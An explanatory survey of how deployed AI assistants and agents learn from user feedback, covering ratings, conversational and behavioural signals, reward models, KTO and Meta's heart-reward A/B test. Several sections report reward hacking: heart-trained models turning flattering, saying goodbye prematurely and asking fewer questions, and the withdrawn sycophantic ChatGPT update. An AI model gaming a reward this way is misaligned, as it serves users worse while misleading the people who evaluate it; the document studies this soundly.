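# Learning from user feedback in deployed AI assistants and agents: signals, side effects and change control

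## What it means for a deployed assistant to learn from its users

A deployed assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Meta AI, is an AI system based on a language model that a company has released and that people use for their own purposes. An agent is an assistant that can also act through tools, such as by searching the web, running commands on a computer or editing the files of a software project, and it often takes many steps before it reports back. An assistant or agent learns from its users when their reactions to what it has done change what it does later. The change may affect every user or only the person who reacted, and it may take effect in the next message or months later.

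Companies want assistants to learn from their users partly because annotators and simulations are imperfect substitutes for those users. Much of the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant relies on paid annotators, who judge answers under written guidelines. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, argue that annotators represent users poorly once a system serves huge numbers of people with different goals. Developers of coding agents can also train in simulated programming environments, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, write about Cursor's coding agent, Composer, that the user is much harder to simulate than the computer.

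### One request, followed round the cycle

A developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads the project, edits two files and reports that the test now passes. The developer accepts the change to one file, undoes the change to the other and types, "Don't touch the public interface."

All of that is the user's reaction. The product's software logs part of it, perhaps the undone edit and the text of the message, and this recorded signal always leaves out some of what happened. For example, the log will not show that the developer undid the second edit because a colleague was working on the same file. The company also may not be allowed to train on everything it logs. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training*, the company trains on chats and coding sessions from its consumer products if the user has allowed it, if its systems have flagged the conversation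 for safety review, or if the user has otherwise opted in, such as by joining a testing programme.

Next, the company has to interpret the record, usually with another model or a fixed rule. It has to decide whether the undone edit was a bad one, and whether the instruction about the public interface applies to this project, this developer, or programming in general. It can then update the agent by retraining the model or storing a note for later use. The agent then behaves slightly differently, and users react to the changed behavior.

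That last step makes the cycle a feedback loop, because the system's behaviour shapes the feedback it later learns from. Suppose the company counts every surviving edit as a success. Small edits survive more often because they give users less to object to, so training could teach the agent to avoid larger ones. The next batch of data would then contain mostly small edits and little evidence of whether users would have welcomed larger ones. Users also adapt. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, expect people to write more feedback into their messages once they know that models learn from it.

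### Three kinds of signal

An explicit rating is a judgement the user gives deliberately through the interface, such as a thumbs up or down, a star rating or a choice between two answers. Its usefulness depends heavily on what the company stores with it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes asks "How is Claude doing this session?" According to Anthropic, a reply records only the rating and nothing from the session. A company can use such ratings to track average satisfaction, but it cannot train on answers it has not kept. Claude Code also has a feedback command that sends the session transcript with the user's feedback. Anthropic keeps those transcripts for five years and may use the feedback to improve its products.

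Conversational feedback is what the user's next message shows about the last answer. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) sorts it into five kinds: the user repeats or rephrases the request, points out an error and corrects it, points out an error without correcting it, asks for clarification, or expresses approval. The developer's remark about the public interface is a correction. Cursor tracks how often Composer users send a dissatisfied follow-up.

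A behavioural signal is a user action that the company interprets as a judgement of the assistant's work. For Composer, Jackson and colleagues measure whether the agent's edit persists in the codebase. Developers don't keep code in order to rate the agent, so the company has to infer their judgement. That inference can be wrong in both directions, because developers may keep bad code they have not read or delete good code when plans change.

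Implicit signals consist of conversational feedback and behavioural signals. They are attractive because developers can collect them without asking users for feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses conversation logs because requests for direct feedback can disrupt users. Researchers do not all use the term the same way. Han and colleagues call the heart that a user can attach to one of Meta AI's messages an implicit signal, but it is an explicit rating under the definition above, because the user makes a deliberate judgement by pressing and holding the message and picking the heart.

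### How training turns reactions into behaviour

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. In this sense it is a policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each action in a given situation. The model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, determine these probabilities, and training adjusts the weights. A checkpoint is one saved version of the weights.

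Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates it with a thermostat that at first switches the heater on and off at random. The thermostat earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. Over many trials, it repeats the actions that earned points more often, until it heats the room only when it is cold. For an assistant, the situation is the conversation so far, the action is a whole answer, and the reward is a score for that answer.

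No instrument measures the quality of an answer, so developers get the score from a reward model, a second model trained to predict how good an answer is or how users will react to it. Han and colleagues trained theirs on a million examples, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the latest prompt, Meta AI's answer, and a label for whether the user had given the answer a heart. The model estimates the chance of a heart for any answer, including answers that no user has seen. Training the assistant on these estimates can raise the predicted chance of a heart without serving users any better, which is called reward hacking.

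Developers usually add a brake: a penalty that grows as the new policy moves away from the old one. Training then maximises

average reward − β × distance from the old policy

where β sets the strength of the brake. The usual distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each answer, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average over the answers that the new policy gives. Say the old model gave two answers to some question equally often, and the reward model scores one of them 1 and the other 0. With no penalty, training pushes towards giving the favoured answer every time. With β at 1, the best trade-off is to give it about 73% of the time; at 0.5, about 88%; at 0.1, more than 99.9%. A weak brake is close to none. The choice of starting point matters too, because a company that measures each update only from the previous release puts no limit on the total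 distance over many releases.

Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimisation, which Lambert calls the most prominent of them, makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. It measures both against the old model, which limits how far the new model moves from it. Users supply pairs directly when they pick one of two displayed answers. Jin and colleagues also built pairs from ordinary conversation. They took messages in which a user tried again and gave feedback, had a model rewrite its earlier answer accordingly, and treated the rewrite as preferred and the original as rejected. An answer is preferred only relative to the other in its pair, and Lambert points out that both may be wrong.

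Training works best on on-policy data, meaning reactions to answers from the version being trained. Complaints about an older model may concern mistakes that the current one no longer makes. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use the term more loosely, for data from the current family of models. Cursor tries to keep its data on-policy in the strict sense as far as it can, which is one reason it releases new versions of Composer as often as every five hours.

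Companies run A/B tests to find out whether an update changed anything for users. They give randomly chosen users different versions and compare the results. Han and colleagues tested three versions of Meta's assistant that differed only in how much weight training had put on predicted hearts, and counted the hearts each version received. Because users are assigned at random, a difference too large to be explained by chance must come from the versions. The test does not detect effects that the company does not measure or that appear only after the test ends.

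### Where the change is stored

Retraining is only one way for an assistant to learn from user feedback. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) divides the research on continual learning from feedback into changes to the model's parameters (its weights) and memory outside them. In a working product, feedback can change behaviour in more places than these two, and the differences between them matter to anyone who has to trace a change back to its cause.

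| Place | Whom a change affects | How soon | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Everyone whom the company serves with that checkpoint | After training and release: hours at the fastest, often weeks or months | Nobody can read it off the numbers; it shows only in behaviour |
| Reward model | Nobody at first; everyone once the company uses it to train or choose a new policy | At the next training run or release decision | The developers |
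| System prompt | Everyone who uses that product or configuration | From the next conversation, as a rule | Whoever wrote it; users if the company publishes it |
| Memory | Usually one user, sometimes a team or project | From the next message or conversation | The company, and the user where the product displays it |
| Skill file | Whoever has the file: one user, a team or every customer | The next time the agent loads it | Anyone who can open the file |

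A system prompt is text that the company, or a business building on the company's model, puts before the user's first message. If many users complain about long answers, either can add an instruction such as "keep answers short" to the prompt. A skill file holds instructions for one type of task, such as releasing a new version of a program, and an agent loads the file when that task comes up. The agent in the example could add the rule about public interfaces to such a file.

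Memory is stored text about a user or about past tasks that the software puts into the model's context. BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot from Meta, had a simple form of it. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the user confirms that their cat is black. The system condenses this to a sentence about having a black cat, stores the sentence, and can retrieve it when a later answer needs it. The model's weights don't change. A person can also read and delete a stored sentence, whereas training blends the reactions of thousands of people into the same weights, and no one can simply remove a single reaction afterwards.

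Where an assistant should store what it learns from feedback depends on how widely the feedback applies. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. The correction is right for that user, but training it into the model's weights would push everyone's pasta recipes towards vegan. They used a model to classify whether pieces of negative feedback from real conversations should apply to all future users who asked the same thing, and only 47.9% were classified that way. A human annotator checked 165 of these classifications and agreed with 86.1% of them. On this estimate, around half of such feedback should be stored in one user's memory or not at all, and a company that trains on all of it will train its model to apply some users' preferences to everyone else.

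The reward model is the easiest place to overlook, because changing it doesn't immediately change any answers. Its effects come later and can last a long time. Han and colleagues recommend using theirs to check new models before release, alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. Hearts that users gave months earlier then help determine which models later users get, including models that were never trained on hearts.

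### From clicks to assistants

Recommender systems, which choose the videos or products to show each person, learned from users long before chatbots did. Their designers already distinguished explicit feedback, such as star ratings, from implicit feedback. *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback* (2021) gives clicks, video watches and purchases as examples of the implicit kind, and describes them as only weak evidence of what a person likes. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) explained that the site had been choosing suggestions by the number of clicks. YouTube admitted that August that this had rewarded videos for attracting clicks rather than for holding viewers. The site switched to watch time, and views fell by 20% at once. Watch time was also flawed, since people stay up late watching videos they later regret. YouTube therefore began asking viewers for ratings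 of one to five stars, and trained what was in effect a reward model to predict the ratings of viewers who had not replied.

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its users, in 2016 and withdrew it within a day because users had drawn it into abusive posts. When Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website in August 2022, Shuster and colleagues cited Tay as a warning and planned to retrain the model in large batches instead of updating it as people talked to it. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that evaluators judged 94.4% of the retrained version's responses good, against 85.3% for the original, although about 30% of the people who had talked to BlenderBot 3 were hostile or trying to trip it up. By then ChatGPT had made assistants a mass product, and companies could ask millions of people to rate answers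 with a thumbs up or down, or to choose between two answers. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company trains on these ratings or only uses them to compare models. Meta, however, has described training on hearts, and Cursor has described training on edits and replies. OpenAI has said that thumbs data played a part in the April 2025 ChatGPT update, which it withdrew within days because the model flattered users.

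## Choosing which user signals to collect

Meta, Cursor and OpenAI each chose different user reactions to learn from. The choice is hard because the most common reactions tend to be weak evidence of quality, and few users give clear verdicts.

| | Explicit rating | Conversational feedback | Behavioural signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often | Rare | Common in long conversations, though praise is rare | Almost every session leaves some trace |
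| Who gives it | Mostly people who are very pleased or very annoyed | People who still want something from the assistant | Everyone, but only on tasks that call for the action |
| What it reveals | Approval or disapproval, seldom the reason | Often what was wrong and how to fix it | What the user did; the company infers the verdict |
| How soon it arrives | Within minutes, often at the end of a conversation | With the next message | From a fraction of a second (mouse movements) to weeks (returning to the product) |
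| How it misleads | The people who rate differ from those who don't | A follow-up question can look like a complaint | Inaction can look like disapproval, and people act for many reasons |

### How often users react

The best public evidence on conversational feedback comes from WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in exchange for sharing their logs. Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the users' messages. It classed 27.07% as opening requests, 40.40% as new requests, 26.51% as new attempts at the same request with feedback, 4.77% as new attempts without feedback, and 1.25% as praise. Opening requests can't contain feedback, since there is no answer yet to react to. Of the remaining messages, about 36% contained feedback and 1.7% contained praise. Jin and colleagues suggest that praise is rare because satisfied users simply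 leave.

Explicit ratings are far rarer. Han and colleagues report hearts on about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages. The WildChat figures are shares of user messages, while the heart figure is a share of assistant messages. Users and assistants mostly take turns, so the two totals should be similar, and the difference in denominator can't explain a gap of more than two hundredfold. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites another common figure from earlier work, that 1–3% of users give a thumbs up or down. The denominator matters more here because the figure is a share of people. Someone who reads two hundred answers and rates one counts as a user who gives feedback, but has rated only 0.5% of the answers.

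The 26.51% figure is probably too high as a measure of complaints. The classifier was given the user's first request and the current one, but not the assistant's answer in between. Some cases are still clear, such as the user who had asked for a 2,000-word essay and wrote back "i said 2000 + word". Another user asked what wearing a hood means in a fictional world, and then how different social classes there see it. Jin and colleagues count this as feedback on the first answer, but the user may have liked that answer and wanted to know more. The same doubt applies to their finding that new attempts with feedback make up 83.15% of messages after the fifth turn, because anyone still on the original subject by then is likely to be counted.

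In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) used a classifier that did see the assistant's work to label senior software engineers' replies to a coding assistant inside the company. The classifier, which was told to choose "neutral" when in doubt, labelled 76.6% of the replies neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. It was most often confident about the negative replies, with high confidence in 81.8% of them, against 18.7% of the neutral ones. These engineers differ from WildChat's users in too many ways to compare the rates directly, but complaints far outnumber praise in both groups, so a company that learns from replies will learn mostly what its assistant should stop doing.

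Liu and colleagues labelled feedback by hand in conversations from WildChat and LMSYS, a collection from a website where people compare language models. Feedback grew more common as the LMSYS conversations went on, appearing in 43 of 74 second messages and in 24 of 25 messages from the fifth onwards. In WildChat it was common throughout, appearing in 30 of 34 second messages and 85 of 86 from the fifth onwards. These rates are too high to apply to ordinary use, because the LMSYS conversations came from a set that earlier researchers had already labelled for feedback, and the 34 from WildChat averaged about six user messages each, against 2.54 turns in the collection as a whole. The trend is plausible, since people who got what they wanted have less reason to send a fifth message. A company that collects all conversational feedback will therefore hear most from users whose tasks went badly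 or took a long time.

No company can label millions of conversations by hand, so the quality of this signal depends on the model that detects it. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on their hand-labelled conversations. It found only 35.9% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged did contain feedback. The human annotators agreed with each other fairly well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so most of the errors came from the model. GPT-4o-mini is small and old, and a current model would probably do better, but a company still has to check its detector against human labels before relying on its counts.

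### What users reward

Even praise can be unsafe to learn from. Liu and colleagues used an automatic toxicity rater to compare prompts that had led to praise, prompts that had led to complaints, and random prompts, with 1,000 of each from two conversation collections, LMSYS and WildChat. The praised prompts were slightly more toxic in both collections. When the researchers read some of the conversations, they found users praising the assistant for going along with improper requests. The praised prompts were also the worst written in LMSYS, where many were attempts to get the model to break its rules, but they were the best written on average in WildChat, perhaps because people who set a clear and difficult task thank the assistant when it succeeds.

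The differences in toxicity are small and come from the same unreliable detector. Still, a company that rewards every praised answer without checking the request will reward some of the compliance that its safety training is meant to prevent. Complaints seem to have less of this problem. Refusals made up less than 3% of answers in every group and were no more common before complaints, so users were mostly complaining about poor answers.

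According to *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), the people who click thumbs up or down are mostly at the extremes of satisfaction. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers and 800 of them satisfy the user. If 1% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied ones click a thumb, the company receives 8 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down, which is 29% approval even though 80% of the answers were satisfactory. In the paper's simulations, where the skew toward thumbs down ranged from 1:1 to 30:1, the plain average missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but it needed prior estimates of how often satisfied users click and how much more often dissatisfied ones do. A company can get these estimates by asking a random sample of users directly.

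Averages can still be useful for comparing two versions in an A/B test, provided that the update doesn't change who clicks. Training is less forgiving, because the reward model learns whatever pattern predicts a click. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe several such patterns in Meta's character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger:

- Users often gave no thumb to an early clarifying question and then gave one to the final answer. Models trained to predict thumbs came to prefer long answers to clarifying questions.
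- Thumbs up clustered at the end of conversations, where people say thank you and good night, so the models learned to favour flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied by activity, for example between romantic role play and image generation. A model could predict the reaction by recognising the activity, without judging the answer.
- The models relied too much on the user's mood in earlier turns and too little on the latest answer.

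Nie and colleagues also tried a behavioural signal, continuation, which is whether the user sends another message within ten minutes. In the end they used only two signals, predicted thumbs up and predicted continuation. They judged both unsuitable as a direct reward and used them only to help choose training examples.

### Silence is not a "no"

Behavioural signals don't seem to depend on which users click feedback buttons, since every user produces some, but most record only one kind of event. A product can log that a user copied an answer, but it has no matching event for a user who disliked one. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems that follow from this.

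One problem with recording when users copy an answer is that it doesn't show which answers were bad. A user who reads a good answer and moves on without copying it leaves the same record as a user who found the answer useless. If the company labels every uncopied answer as bad, it trains its reward model to score many good answers as bad.

User signals can also suffer from selection bias, because some answers are more likely than others to draw any reaction. People copy a good paragraph into a report, but they rarely copy a good reply in a chat about their day. A reward model trained on what users copy would score the chat reply lower, no matter how much the user enjoyed it.

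The method that Wang and colleagues propose, ImplicitRM, treats a copy as the product of two hidden facts:

copied = liked × active

The method uses two variables, "liked" and "active", each either 1 or 0. "Liked" is 1 if the user was satisfied with the answer, and "active" is 1 if the user would copy the answer when satisfied with it. Only users who are both satisfied and active copy the answer. When there is no copy, the method works out how likely each of the other three combinations is from the estimated chance that the user liked the answer and the estimated chance that the user was active.

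Take two answers that each have an 80% chance of being liked. One is a factual answer that 90% of satisfied users would copy, and the other is a chat reply that 10% of them would copy. Neither user copies anything. The formula then gives these chances:

| Group | Factual answer, not copied | Chat reply, not copied |
|---|---|---|
| Liked, active | 0% (there would be a copy) | 0% (there would be a copy) |
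| Liked, not active | 29% | 78% |
| Disliked, active | 64% | 2% |
| Disliked, not active | 7% | 20% |

Not being copied is fairly strong evidence against the factual answer but almost none against the chat reply. ImplicitRM uses these chances as partial labels. When training the reward model, it counts the uncopied chat reply as 78% liked and 22% disliked. A second model learns how likely each answer is to draw a reaction, then the method recalculates the chances and repeats the cycle. Treating "liked, not active" as a separate group addresses the missing negatives, and estimating activity separately for each answer addresses the selection bias.

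Wang and colleagues tested this on three datasets of rated answers by hiding the ratings and simulating which satisfied users would react. They measured R², the share of the variation in the true ratings that a reward model accounts for. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful answers, a model that treated silence as a "no" reached 0.55 and ImplicitRM reached 0.79. ImplicitRM fell to 0.68 without its correction for satisfied users who don't react, and to 0.65 without its estimate of who reacts, so both corrections helped. On HelpSteer, a dataset about helpfulness, both models scored lower, at 0.12 and 0.31. ImplicitRM's advantage was largest when reactions were rare. On UltraFeedback, the third dataset, it led by about 0.65 when one in ten satisfied users reacted and by about 0.10 when nine in ten did.

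Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if the probabilities of belonging to each group are correct, but in a working product, copy data alone can't guarantee that they are. If 8% of users copy an answer, it could mean that 80% liked it and a tenth of those copied it, or that 10% liked it and 80% of those copied it. Asking some randomly chosen users whether they liked the answer would help distinguish these cases. The method also assumes that a copy means approval, but people also copy text by accident or to show a colleague how bad it is.

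The same reasoning applies to hearts. Wang and colleagues classify likes as implicit feedback, and Han and colleagues do the same with hearts, though both are explicit ratings in the terms used here. A missing heart, however, is not an explicit rating, since nobody deliberately withholds one on 99.9% of messages. Han and colleagues nevertheless labelled every answer without a heart 0 and described 0 as negative feedback. This is harmless if the company only wants to predict hearts, but it is a mistake to read a low score as evidence that users disliked the answer.

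### Watching the mouse and the eyes

When users give too few reactions, developers can record what users do anyway. Chang and colleagues paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to question language models about topics they had heard of but didn't know well. Their website recorded the position of the mouse pointer and, through the worker's webcam, roughly where the worker was looking, about ten times a second. After removing careless work, they had 1,336 multi-turn question-and-answer tasks from 59 workers.

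In 695 of the tasks, the worker saw two answers side by side and chose one. Reward models given only the text predicted the choice about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. Workers tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and to read further down it. Accuracy was 63% without the gaze data and 61% without the mouse data. The mouse data was more informative partly because people have to move the pointer to a long answer to scroll through it.

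The 64% accuracy is probably slightly too high, because Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful measurements using all their data, including the comparisons on which they then tested the model. With every measurement included, accuracy was 61%. They also trained eight small language models on the predicted choices and had another language model score the answers on a ten-point scale. Training on predictions made without the gaze data improved scores by 0.35 points, compared with 0.12 for predictions from text alone.

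A reward model of this kind needs the recording as an input, so unlike an ordinary one, it can't score an answer that nobody has read. People would have to read the new answers in every round of training.

The workers in the study had agreed to the recording, and the researchers kept no video. Chang and colleagues warn that their results might encourage companies to track mouse or even eye movements without consent. Mouse tracking is the more pressing concern, because a website can follow the pointer without asking for access to any device, whereas a browser normally asks before it turns on a camera. Users who don't want to rate an answer can ignore the thumbs, but they can't avoid revealing how they read it without leaving the product, and they may never learn that they're being tracked. The benefit is a gain of six to nine percentage points in predicting which of two answers a person preferred.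 To justify the tracking, a company would need to show that it couldn't get the same information by asking a few more people.

### Questions to ask of a candidate signal

Han and colleagues chose hearts because they wanted a signal that was plentiful enough to train on, correlated with long-term satisfaction, and was easy to read as positive or negative. They admit that the choice often begins with "vibes". To check the second criterion, they measured whether new users were still active in their second week. Users whose rate of hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for some differences in early use, but it doesn't show that answers that earn hearts make people stay, because people who arrive enthusiastic may both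 give more hearts and stay longer.

The Qwen Team asks whether a signal is easy to collect at scale, how much of the user's intent it reflects, and whether it stays reliable once a model is trained to maximise it. The team regards users as the most faithful judges available, because the intent is theirs. But users who know what they want may still be unable to tell whether they got it. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) identifies verifiability as one of four barriers to good user feedback, along with common ground, communication and informativeness.

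Before collecting a signal, then, a company should be able to answer these questions:

- Who gives it, and on which tasks? If most of it comes from one activity or a few heavy users, the model will learn their tastes.
- Which answer does it refer to? A thumb at the end of a conversation may be a verdict on the last message, on the whole exchange, or on the user's mood.
- What will the company record when the user does nothing? "Unknown" is usually more accurate than "no".
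- What else could cause it? People may return to a product because they have a deadline, whether or not they liked the last answer.
- How could a model get more of it without helping anyone? If the team can think of a cheap trick, such as a warmer goodbye, training may well find it too.
- Does it arrive while it is still useful? Han and colleagues found that slow signals such as retention are hard to model and hard to connect to particular answers.
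- Would users object if they knew about it? A signal that works only as long as nobody notices the collection is a poor foundation for a product.
- Could the user see the outcome? Anyone can check whether a poem rhymes. Few people can check a summary of a contract they haven't read, and users may thank an agent for a task that it has in fact failed.

Signals that arrive quickly are often weaker evidence of whether an agent's work is good. A developer who accepts an edit as soon as the agent reports a passing test has judged only the report. If the edit is still there a month later, after other people have run the code, that is better evidence that it works. But Cursor can replace a version of Composer within hours, so this evidence would arrive long after the version it describes was gone. One solution is to train on the fast signal and use the slow one as a check, following a sample of accepted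 edits long enough to learn how many of them users had to repair.

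## Training on ratings that users give deliberately

Few users click a thumb or a heart, but those who do tell the company what they thought of the answer, so it doesn't have to infer this from an edit or a copied paragraph. The two main ways to use these ratings are to train the assistant directly on the rated answers, and to train a reward model to predict ratings and then train the assistant to write answers with high predicted ratings. Direct training is simpler, but a reward model can score answers that nobody has rated, which matters when users rate about one message in a thousand.

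### Training directly on rated answers

Direct preference optimisation needs two answers to the same prompt, but thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings rarely come in such pairs. One user likes an answer about tax, another dislikes a poem, and neither has seen an alternative. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that can use these ratings without pairing them. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after two psychologists who argued that people judge an outcome against a reference point. The method likewise scores each answer against a reference point.

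For each rated answer, KTO first calculates how far training has moved the answer's probability:

r = log(new probability ÷ old probability)

It then gives the answer a value, using one formula for good answers and another for bad ones:

value if rated good = w₁ × σ(β × (r − z))

value if rated bad = w₂ × σ(β × (z − r))

Training maximises the average value. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, with 0 mapped to 0.5. The number β sets how quickly the value levels off, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights for good and bad answers. The reference point z is the average of r over the new model's own answers, which is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

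Suppose that β and w₁ are both 1, and training doubles the probability of a good answer, so r is 0.69. The answer's value rises from 0.50 to 0.67 if z is still 0, but stays at 0.50 if the model has changed so much overall that z is also 0.69. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that crude changes to all the model's behaviour therefore don't raise the value, and that the model has to learn what makes the good answers good.

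KTO needs no pairs because it compares every answer with z, whereas direct preference optimisation compares a good answer with a rejected one. Measuring z exactly would be slow, so the software estimates it by matching each prompt with an answer to some other prompt in the same small batch and averaging r over these mismatches. If the average is negative, it uses 0.

To check that KTO didn't depend on paired answers, Ethayarajh and colleagues took a dataset of pairs and kept only one answer from each. A small open model trained with KTO on these answers solved 50.0% of the school maths problems in the GSM8K test. The same model solved 40.0% after direct preference optimisation on the full pairs, and 53.5% after KTO on both answers. In another experiment, they removed 90% of the good answers, and KTO still did better than direct preference optimisation on all the data.

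When one kind of rating is scarce, they recommend raising its weight until the good answers count for between 1 and 1.5 times as much in total as the bad ones. A company with 8 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down would weight each thumbs up 2.5 to 3.75 times as heavily as a thumbs down. This corrects for the shortage of positive ratings, but not for differences between users who leave ratings and those who don't.

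These tests leave out the hardest part of learning from real thumbs, which is that a thumb reflects more than the quality of the answer. When researchers split up a pair, they still know that the "good" answer beat another answer to the same prompt. A user's thumb also depends on the topic, the user's mood, and whether this user ever clicks thumbs at all, and KTO treats all of these influences as information about the answer. *ToolRec* (2026) gives some idea of how much this matters in a live on-device assistant that recommends queries. In a seven-day A/B test, adjusting the preference signals on either the user's side or the system's side brought more clicks than plain KTO, and adjusting both brought the most. Clicks are not deliberate ratings, but ratings have similar biases.

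KTO has some protection against noise, because σ is nearly flat when r is far from z, so examples there have little effect on training. An accidental thumbs down on an answer that the rest of the data strongly supports will therefore do little harm, but a few correct complaints about a habit that the data strongly encourages will also change little. When users disagree about an answer, KTO with equal weights trains the model towards the majority's view. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that this conflicts with many theories of fairness, and warn that the people who give feedback may not represent everyone who uses the model.

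*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the method to programming, where running the code can supply the labels. This avoids the bias that arises when only some users choose to give ratings, but it only works for tasks that a computer can check.

### Training a model to predict hearts

Meta instead trained a reward model, and Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because, of the three ratings they compared, hearts had the strongest positive link with whether new users stayed. But the link is weak. A rise of ten percentage points in the rate of hearts went with 8% higher odds of staying, so if half of new users normally stay, about 52% would stay at the higher rate. Hearts appear on only 0.1% of messages, which makes ten points a very large difference, so the figure mostly reflects the gap between people who gave a heart on their first day and people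 who gave none.

Hearts were so rare that a reward model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart. Han and colleagues therefore added hearted answers until these made up 10% of the million training examples. In a test on 5,000 later conversations, the model scored an answer with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time.

That is less impressive than it sounds because the two answers usually come from different conversations. A model can do well by recognising a warm goodbye or a role-play, whereas training requires it to rank several answers to the same prompt. Han and colleagues tested this kind of ranking on a public dataset of paired answers. A reward model trained on one answer from each pair was only about 3% less accurate than one trained the usual way, and the gap narrowed as the data grew. But this test has the same weakness as those for KTO, because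 the labels still came from comparing two answers to one prompt.

The reward model was better at forecasting changes in hearts. Han and colleagues used it to score ten earlier versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 prompts, and the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when each version went live. However, none of those versions had been trained to earn hearts, and a score that predicts well for ordinary models can stop predicting well once a model is trained to raise it. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so Han and colleagues expected it to be useful only for tone and style.

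### What happened at three weights

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each using the same three reward models. Two of the reward models, for helpfulness and safety, were trained on annotators' comparisons and had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in every version. The third predicted hearts, and its weight was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. During training, the assistant wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Meta then gave the versions to randomly chosen users and collected at least a million prompts for each.

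| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users would give about 1,000 hearts per million messages to the baseline version, so the gains amount to roughly 97 and 280 more. The 95% confidence intervals are 19% to 37% for the larger gain and 1% to 19% for the smaller one. The calculation treats every message as independent, although one person may send dozens, so the real uncertainty is greater. A stricter analysis would probably still show the larger gain, but might not show the smaller one.

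Han and colleagues report that the helpfulness score fell by 4% for the 0.1 version and 16% for the 0.3 version. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between scores, so its zero point is arbitrary. If the scores are on the scale used in training, the differences mean that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the 0.1 version's about 52% of the time, and to the 0.3 version's about 56%.

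At the higher weight, Meta got about one extra heart per 3,600 messages, and the average answer became slightly less helpful. That could still be a good trade if each heart represents many pleased users who didn't click, but a bad one if the hearts came mainly from people who enjoy a particular style.

The breakdown by activity suggests that hearts increased because of a change in style. They rose most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, where users had also given most of the hearts in the training data. The answers had become more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but were about the same length. A company that trains one set of weights for all its users gives them all the new tone, including people who want help with a spreadsheet and never give hearts.

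### Why the assistant said goodbye

Both heart-trained versions tended to close conversations too soon. The version with a heart weight of 0.1 answered a user's mid-conversation greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day. The version with a weight of 0.3 went further, saying goodbye after every message when a user typed gibberish several times.

Users tend to give hearts, like thumbs up on the character chatbots, at the end of a conversation that went well, which is also when they say goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, and the reward model correctly learned this correlation. But the goodbyes hadn't caused the hearts. Training the assistant to score highly on the reward model made it say goodbye more often, without the good conversations that used to come first. Both heart-trained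 versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, because a question keeps a conversation open.

The word "bye" probably explains little of the 28% gain. If messages containing it kept receiving hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the total. The rest must have come from the warmer tone and other ways of closing a conversation, which are harder to count and so harder to notice. Hearts per message can also rise simply because conversations get shorter, so a company should count hearts per conversation and per user as well.

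A habit like this can reinforce itself within a conversation. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text that their reward models scored, so using emojis could not raise the assistant's reward. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the assistant copied the style of earlier turns. Something similar seems to have happened in the gibberish conversation, where the assistant's first goodbye made another more likely. Correcting the reward model is therefore not always enough, and developers may also have to clean the conversations used as training prompts.

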